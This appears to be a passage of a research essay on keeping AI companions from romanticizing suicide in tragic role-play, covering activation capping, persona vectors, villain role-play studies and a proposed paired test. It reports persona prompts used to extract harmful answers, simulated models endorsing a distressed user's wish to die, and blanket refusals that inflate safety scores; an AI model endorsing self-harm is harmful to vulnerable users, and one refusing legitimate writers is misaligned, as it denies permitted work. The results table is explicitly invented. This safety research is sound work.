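The researchers then had AI models simulate users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects. Coding and help with writing kept the models near the Assistant. Therapy-like conversations and discussions of whether AI is conscious moved them away, although nobody had asked them to play a role. Emotional confessions and requests to write in a particular voice tended to produce replies far from the Assistant. The user's latest message predicted the model's position well. This suggests that a single message could shift the model in either direction, so a practical question could help bring it back to the Assistant even if a romantic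 message could then move it away again.

To limit the drift, the researchers used activation capping, which corrects the internal activity whenever it falls below a set level on the axis:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the internal activity at one layer of the network, v is the axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the limit. If the projection h·v is 2 and the limit is 5, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3v and raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 7, the formula leaves h unchanged.

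They applied the cap to several layers of Qwen and Llama models and tested the capped models on 1,100 prompts that used a persona to obtain harmful answers. The cap reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

They also replayed two simulated conversations that touched on suicide. In one, a user who had grown attached to Llama wanted to leave the world behind, and the model endorsed the idea. With the cap, it recognized the message as a sign of serious distress. In the other, Qwen promised a lonely user that it would be with them forever and missed a possible allusion to suicide. With the cap, it suggested contact with other people. Two conversations are too few to establish a success rate, and neither model was playing an assigned character.

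The cap might well flatten legitimate characters. It still allows role-play, since the capped Qwen agreed to play a broker who dealt in inside information, while refusing or redirecting the unethical requests. But the axis measures distance from the Assistant, not harm. An angel and a demon were about equally far out, though the demon gave more harmful answers, and the cap would pull both back. Dramatic and enigmatic traits also go with distance, at least in Qwen, so a capped Adrian might sound like a consultant. Lu and colleagues didn't test fiction. A company could apply the cap only when another system detects distress, but then it would depend on that system to detect distress that is only hinted at.

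### Screening examples with persona vectors

The Assistant Axis builds on persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. Like the directions used in *Concept Influence*, each vector corresponds to a single trait, such as sycophancy, so it might distinguish angels from demons.

To make a vector for romanticized death, researchers could average the model's internal activity while it writes lines like Willem's, then subtract the average for equally tender lines in which the lovers elope to a cottage. They could run each of the company's 10,000 romantic conversations through the model, project the activity onto this vector, and have people read the highest-scoring ones. Researchers could then add an inoculation instruction, a comment or a new ending to those conversations, and the readers could exempt accounts of survival that scored high because they describe the same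 temptation.

This might not find the right conversations. The shortcut in *Concept Influence*, which ranks texts similarly, sometimes failed when the training examples didn't resemble the behavior. Vetter and colleagues found that the features that changed most during bad training didn't have the strongest effect on behavior. Researchers should therefore check that adding the vector makes a character romanticize death before they use it to sort conversations.

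Sorting training examples well could matter a lot. When Paulo and colleagues trained models on only 5% of a set of bad advice, one selection produced misaligned answers up to 60% of the time and another only 20%. However, they chose the examples with influence scores and a safety classifier, so the result doesn't show that persona vectors would be a good way to choose them.

The vectors can also be used during training, in a method that resembles inoculation but needs no written instruction. Wichers and colleagues describe how Chen's team pushed a model toward an unwanted trait during training to reduce the pressure on it to learn that trait. The developer removes the push afterwards. Since there is no instruction, a user can't bring the trait back by repeating one by accident, but a conversation that puts the model in a similar internal state still might.

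### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Stage | Evidence | Cost | Tested on suicide-related role-play? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Pretraining | Harmful compliance fell from 20.0% to 8.4% when Maini and colleagues added them | High: label the text and train a new model | No |
| Rewriting | Pretraining | Compliance fell to 33.6%, from 38.8% with raw text | High: the rewritten set had over 100 billion tokens | No |
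| Commentary | Pretraining | Better than filtering in the models of Minder and colleagues | High: a new model, though the comments are short | No |
| Inoculation prompting | Fine-tuning | Worked in many settings, but similar prompts can bring the behavior back | Very low: one instruction | No |
| Leaving the character | Fine-tuning | Indirect | Moderate: careful examples, preferably checked by clinicians | No |
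| Activation capping | While the model is in use | Nearly 60% fewer harmful replies to persona prompts | Low, but needs access to the model's internals | Two simulated conversations, with no assigned character |
| Persona vectors | Before or during fine-tuning | Indirect for screening | Low: one pass through the examples | No |

A company that builds companions on somebody else's model can't use the first three methods, because the pretraining is already over. Its best option is probably to train the model to leave the character, since that directly teaches the behavior that a user in danger needs and still lets Willem be tragic for the novelist. Inoculation is easy enough to be worth adding, but the company should test it under the conditions most likely to break it. It can give the model descriptions like "You are Willem, a passionate romantic hero", along with jokes, opposites and ordinary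 character sheets, and count how often Willem proposes a wedding in which everyone dies.

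## Tests of whether a safer model can still write tragedy

A company could stop Willem from proposing his wedding by making the model so restrictive that it won't write him at all. That might make the distressed user safer, but the novelist would lose her chapter 19. Any method that makes romanticized death rarer therefore also needs a test of whether the model can still write a tragedy for someone who wants one.

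### What the model has to be able to do

In a tragedy, the ending has to follow from the plot. By chapter 19 Hanna and Willem have run out of choices, or believe they have, and the reader has watched it happen. If a storm sank the ferry, the book would be sad but not tragic. Hanna's despair also has to be convincing enough that a reader is tempted by Willem's offer.

The book must also present a view other than Willem's. The narrator of chapter 19 calls the deaths a wedding, and in chapter 20 Hanna's sister finds the empty room. A narrator who interrupted to explain that Willem was wrong would spoil the effect about as badly as one who kept agreeing with him to the last page.

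Role-play has no narrator and often no ending, so any distance from Willem has to come from his own lines, such as a moment when his nerve fails, or from the model breaking character. A model that writes tragic prose well could therefore still be bad at tragic role-play, and a test should cover both.

### What happens to villains

No study found so far has measured how safety training changes a model's tragic lovers. The nearest evidence concerns villains. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, asked 18 model versions to play 800 characters from fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels. Jean Valjean from *Les Misérables* is a moral paragon, and the sadistic boy king Joffrey from *Game of Thrones* is a villain. Each model received a profile and a scene, along with an instruction to perform as an expert actor. An AI judge then listed everything that was out of character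 and rated each lapse from 1 to 5. The score was

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1M + 0.15T

where D is the sum of the ratings, M is the worst single rating, and T is the number of turns the character spoke. The last term compensates for the extra chances to slip up in a longer dialogue.

| Type of character | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragon | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoist | 2.71 |
| Villain | 2.62 |

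The largest drop comes when characters become selfish, before they become malicious. In one scene, two scheming rulers are supposed to probe each other for weaknesses. GLM-4.6, the model with the best villain score, wrote a tense battle of wits, while Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match. This suggests that a model can still write a dark character as aggressive after it has stopped writing the character with subtlety.

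Yi and colleagues blame safety training, and point out that the Claude models, which are known for it, ranked much lower at playing villains than in general chat. But models from DeepSeek and Alibaba took the last two places. Characters described as loyal also lost more points than manipulative ones at every moral level where both appeared, and it isn't obvious why safety training would make loyalty harder to portray. Villains were also scarce in the source material, at 2.6% of the portrayals, so the models may have had fewer examples to learn from.

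Comparing one model before and after a stage of training gives better evidence. In *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 3.1 before and after it was trained to produce the replies people prefer. The model played scenes with three characters, and the researchers counted a scene as immoral if at least two of the characters were immoral. GPT-4o judged the results.

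| | Before preference training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity to character, moral scenes | 15.9 | 16.7 |
| Fidelity to character, immoral scenes | 13.4 | 7.0 |
| Storyline quality, immoral scenes | 26.7 | 40.0 |

Preference training roughly halved fidelity to the immoral characters, yet the judge rated their stories higher. A test that reported only overall quality would have shown an improvement. Preference training rewards helpful replies in general, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of safety training.

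The damage was also uneven, with personality traits such as extraversion holding up fairly well and goals and moral values suffering most. If the same happened to Willem, he would remain passionate and eloquent but lose his plan. A company might welcome that in a companion, but the novelist would get a love scene instead of the catastrophe she needed.

The model may still have the ability even when its writing doesn't show it. Jun and colleagues had two smaller models make predictions from a character's full profile and from the same profile with the immoral parts removed, then exaggerated the difference between the predictions as each model wrote. In one model, fidelity in immoral scenes rose from 6.4 to 14.4, with no loss in moral scenes. A similar method might help a novelist restore Willem's plan, but anyone who controlled how an AI companion generates text could use it too.

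Willem isn't a villain, and Yi and colleagues would probably class him as flawed but good. Models played such characters almost as well as paragons, so villain scores may exaggerate how much trouble a model would have with him. They also don't measure whether a model can portray despair, which is a different skill from portraying malice.

### How much a famous name supplies

A model may need very little description of a tragic character it already learned about in training. *CHARISMA* (Javadi, Róg and colleagues, 2026) used film characters and public figures as ready-made personalities in simulated conversations, relying on what models had already learned about them. Vetter and colleagues cite this work as evidence that a name alone produces behavior true to the character, including hostile behavior from villains.

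The published scores support this indirectly. A follow-up paper, *Personality Anchoring for Social Simulation* (Javadi, Aksa and colleagues, 2026), reports on 1,010 conversations between pairs of such characters. Two agreeable characters achieved their shared goal 62% of the time, compared with 6% for two disagreeable ones, so the characters evidently acted according to their temperaments. But achieving a shared goal doesn't measure how well a model plays a villain, let alone Heathcliff.

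Removing a character's name tests more directly how much the name contributes. *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation* (Peng and Chen, 2026) replaced each character's name with a placeholder and left the rest of the profile unchanged. On a Chinese benchmark, GPT-4o's average score for staying in character fell from 2.88 to 2.79 out of 5. The scores of Gemini 2.0 Flash and a large Llama model hardly changed. However, the other characters kept their names, so a model could still recognize Harry Potter, for example, from friends called Ron and Hermione.

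Jun and colleagues likewise found little difference between famous and invented characters, but their profiles averaged about 600 words. A name probably matters most when the model has little other information about the character, and many Character.AI creators write only a greeting. A test of tragic writing should therefore include famous lovers, invented ones, and some with only a line or two of description, because a model might otherwise pass by reproducing parts of *Wuthering Heights*.

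### Happy endings, or just tidy ones?

If assistant models already avoid unhappy endings, a safety method could make the problem worse without anyone noticing. There is good evidence that they prefer tidy endings, but weaker evidence that they prefer happy ones.

Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026), in *StoryScope*, worked out a writing prompt for each of 10,272 published short stories and gave the prompts to five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Gemini 3 Flash, which was also one of the five, then recorded 304 features of every story, most of them about plot and character rather than style. Several bear on tragedy:

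| Feature | Human stories | AI stories |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator explains the theme | 52% | 77% |
| Protagonist is morally ambivalent | 59% | 38% |
| Protagonist's choices drive the resolution | 46% | 69% |
| Ending turns on understanding or acceptance | 27% | 47% |
| No subplots | 57% | 79% |

The first row is a problem for a story whose narrator is supposed to keep her opinions to herself. The third could help, since Hanna and Willem choose their deaths. The fourth is harder to interpret, because acceptance isn't the same as happiness. A story in which Hanna grows calm and accepts that death is where she belongs would count as acceptance, but it would also romanticize self-destruction. So a model that favors peaceful endings isn't necessarily safer.

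The models did include some darkness. Gemini 3 Flash gave 88% of its stories bleak, oppressive settings, but it also wrote the tidiest endings of the five models.

In some earlier studies, models wrote more cheerful stories. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) examined 11,800 stories by GPT-4o mini, 50 for each of 236 countries. In a typical story, someone in a small town settles a minor conflict by reviving a tradition, and romance is almost absent. *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026) describes Chinese models that kept writing novels in which a hero sets out, defeats an enemy and triumphs. But GPT-4o mini is a small, old model, and neither study included prompts for tragedy, so the results reflect the models' defaults rather than what they can write on request.

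Post-training appears to reduce conflict more than sorrow. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li and colleagues had OLMo continue stories from *The New Yorker*. About 20% of sentences in the human versions expressed conflict, compared with 47% for the model after pretraining alone and 7.5% after all its post-training. Sadness and loss stayed fairly stable after the first stage of post-training. The fully trained model might therefore write Hanna's grief well enough but include too few of the quarrels that lead to it, which would make the deaths seem unearned. A model with only pretraining would write too much conflict and turn the ferry family's story into melodrama. Li and colleagues did not study readers and make no claim about which versions were better.

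A model's stories can also be well made individually but too similar to each other. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories by ten models with human stories written for an online forum and found the models' plots consistently more alike. Telling a model what to avoid didn't solve the problem, and neither did raising the temperature, which makes its word choice more random. Hamilton and Mimno, who also found the recurring lighthouses, report that 88.3% of the stories they studied contained at least one of 11 stock words.

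### What training on novels adds

Role-play researchers already use novels heavily. Yi and colleagues took their characters from CoSER, a large collection of scenes and dialogue from fiction, and Jun and colleagues used its scoring method for their multi-character scenes. CoSER's creators also trained role-play models on it. Peng and Chen report that training on a character's questions and answers can give even a small model that character's style. They also found that the skill transfers poorly to other characters, so a model trained to play Heathcliff might be no better at playing Willem.

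There is also evidence that training on books improves a model's prose. Russell and colleagues cite work by Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues in which readers preferred the output of AI trained on copyrighted books to the work of expert human writers. They also cite research showing that this kind of training can make a model recite books word for word. In tragic romance, besides the problem of copying, the recited passages might be the ones a safety method was meant to tone down.

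These findings suggest that removing novels from the training data would do some harm, but they don't show how much of the novels' benefit comes from the tragic ones. A model trained on every love story except those that end in death might write beautiful dialogue but be unable to write a tragic ending.

### What the usual measures miss

A refusal count is the easiest measure to collect and probably the least informative. The five models in *StoryScope* refused only 24 of more than 51,000 requests, about one in 2,100. By that standard their freedom to write fiction was nearly perfect, though their narrators lectured and their plots ran on a single track. Refusals also say nothing about whether a model wrote what the user asked for. It may have Hanna's sister burst in just in time. (General assistants already tend to help with suicide-related fiction, sometimes adding advice to seek support.)

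Creative-writing benchmarks usually give a story a few ratings for quality or originality, and the rescue scene could score very well on these. A role-play benchmark may even penalize a model for playing a dark character well. PersonaGym, one of the two that Jun and colleagues used, includes a rating for toxicity control in its average score, and a convincing villain could easily lose points on that rating.

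Scoring formulas can also hide refusals. Suppose a model refuses to play a villain in a one-line reply, and the judge counts the refusal as one lapse of the greatest severity. Yi and colleagues' formula would then give a score of 5 − 2.5 − 0.5 + 0.15 = 2.15. The average score for villains was 2.62, so the refusal would look like a slightly below-average performance.

AI judges do well with specific questions. In *StoryScope*, Gemini's answers about 240 story features closely matched people's, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.84. But "Does the narrator state the theme?" is much easier to answer than "Do you believe in Hanna's despair?" A judge that has been through post-training may also have the same preference for tidy endings that the test is meant to detect.

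Surprise is an unreliable measure of a tragedy's quality. The prologue of *Romeo and Juliet* gives away the ending, and the play is no worse for it. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, does cite research in which human endings beat AI endings on both surprise and readers' preference. *Spoiler Alert* (2026) measures tension by having a model write 100 possible endings at several points in a story, to see how tightly the story limits its ending. That could help show whether a death comes out of nowhere.

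Expert readers are the best available measure of tragedy because they can judge whether a story justifies its ending, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another. Their judgments of quality also don't measure safety, since a speech that moves a novelist might be the most dangerous one to send to a girl in despair. Asking ordinary users wouldn't settle the matter, because they disagree too. Kieserman and colleagues found that some Character.AI users complain that role-play becomes too sexual or violent, while many complain that it isn't sexual or violent enough.

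### A paired test

These faults suggest measuring writing and safety separately, on the same two versions of a model, which differ only in whether they have the safety method.

To test the writing, researchers could prepare 1,200 prompts from people who are clearly writing fiction. Some would ask for a scene of about 1,000 words and others for a role-play of similar length, and the prompts would cover all five tropes. Both versions of the model would answer every prompt. An expert would read each pair of answers in random order, without knowing which version wrote which, and choose the better one. She would also judge which ending is better earned, which despair is more convincing, and which answer leaves more room to disagree with the character. Researchers should remove any helpline notices before she reads, because they would reveal which version wrote the answer, and count them separately.

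A refusal counts as a loss. Without that rule, a model could protect its reputation by attempting only the easy scenes.

The researchers must also decide in advance how much loss they will accept. If the versions are equally good, experts will choose the safer one 50% of the time. Suppose the limit is 45%. The safer version passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies above that, since a merely inconclusive result shouldn't count as proof that nothing was lost. With 1,200 comparisons the interval extends about 2.8 percentage points either way, so the safer version needs to win about 47.9% of them. Two equally good versions would pass about 93% of the time. The reading comes to 2.4 million words, or roughly eight hours each for 20 experts. (If the experts' tastes differ a lot, the true interval is wider.)

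In the safety half of the test, each version has 2,000 role-play conversations with simulated users in distress, some of whom only hint at their distress. Coders count the conversations in which the character romanticizes self-destruction. They also note whether the model broke character to help the user or just refused to continue.

The table gives invented results for two safety methods. To keep the arithmetic simple, the original model never refuses.

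| | Original | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed users: conversations that romanticize death | 120 of 2,000 | 40 of 2,000 | 40 of 2,000 |
| Distressed users: flat refusals | 0 | 0 | 1,340 |
| Romanticizing rate where the model didn't refuse | 6.0% | 2.0% | 6.1% |
| Writers: refusals | 0 of 1,200 | 12 of 1,200 | 804 of 1,200 |
| Writers: experts prefer the safer version, ignoring refusals | – | 49.0% | 50.0% |
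| Writers: the same, counting refusals as losses | – | 48.5% | 16.5% |

Method A cuts romanticizing conversations by two-thirds. Experts choose its writing 582 times out of 1,200, or 48.5% of the time, with a confidence interval of 45.7% to 51.3%, so any loss of quality is within the limit.

Method B has the same headline safety result, but refusals account for all of it. When the model keeps talking to a distressed user, it romanticizes death as often as before. It also refuses writers and people in danger equally often, 67% of the time, so it hasn't learned to distinguish them. Excluding the refusals would leave 396 stories, an even split between the versions, and an interval that starts at 45.1%, so Method B would pass.

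A flat refusal may be better than an invitation to die, but it doesn't give the distressed user the help she needs. If the model had stepped out of character to help her in those 1,340 conversations, while still writing for the novelists, the same drop would have been a real success. The test therefore has to count flat refusals separately from replies in which the model steps out of character to help.

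Even Method A's result could hide a serious loss. Suppose only 60 of the 1,200 prompts asked for a suicide pact, and experts rejected the safer version in 54 of them. If it won half of the remaining comparisons, it would still win 576 overall, or 48%, and pass. A developer who cares about pacts needs a separate limit for them and several hundred more prompts that ask for them. Comparing stories in pairs also can't show whether a version sets every heroine's death in the same place, so researchers should measure how similar each version's stories are to one another.

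Activation capping would be a sensible method to try first because researchers can switch it on and off in the same model, and expert readers would notice within a page if capping made Willem sound like a consultant.
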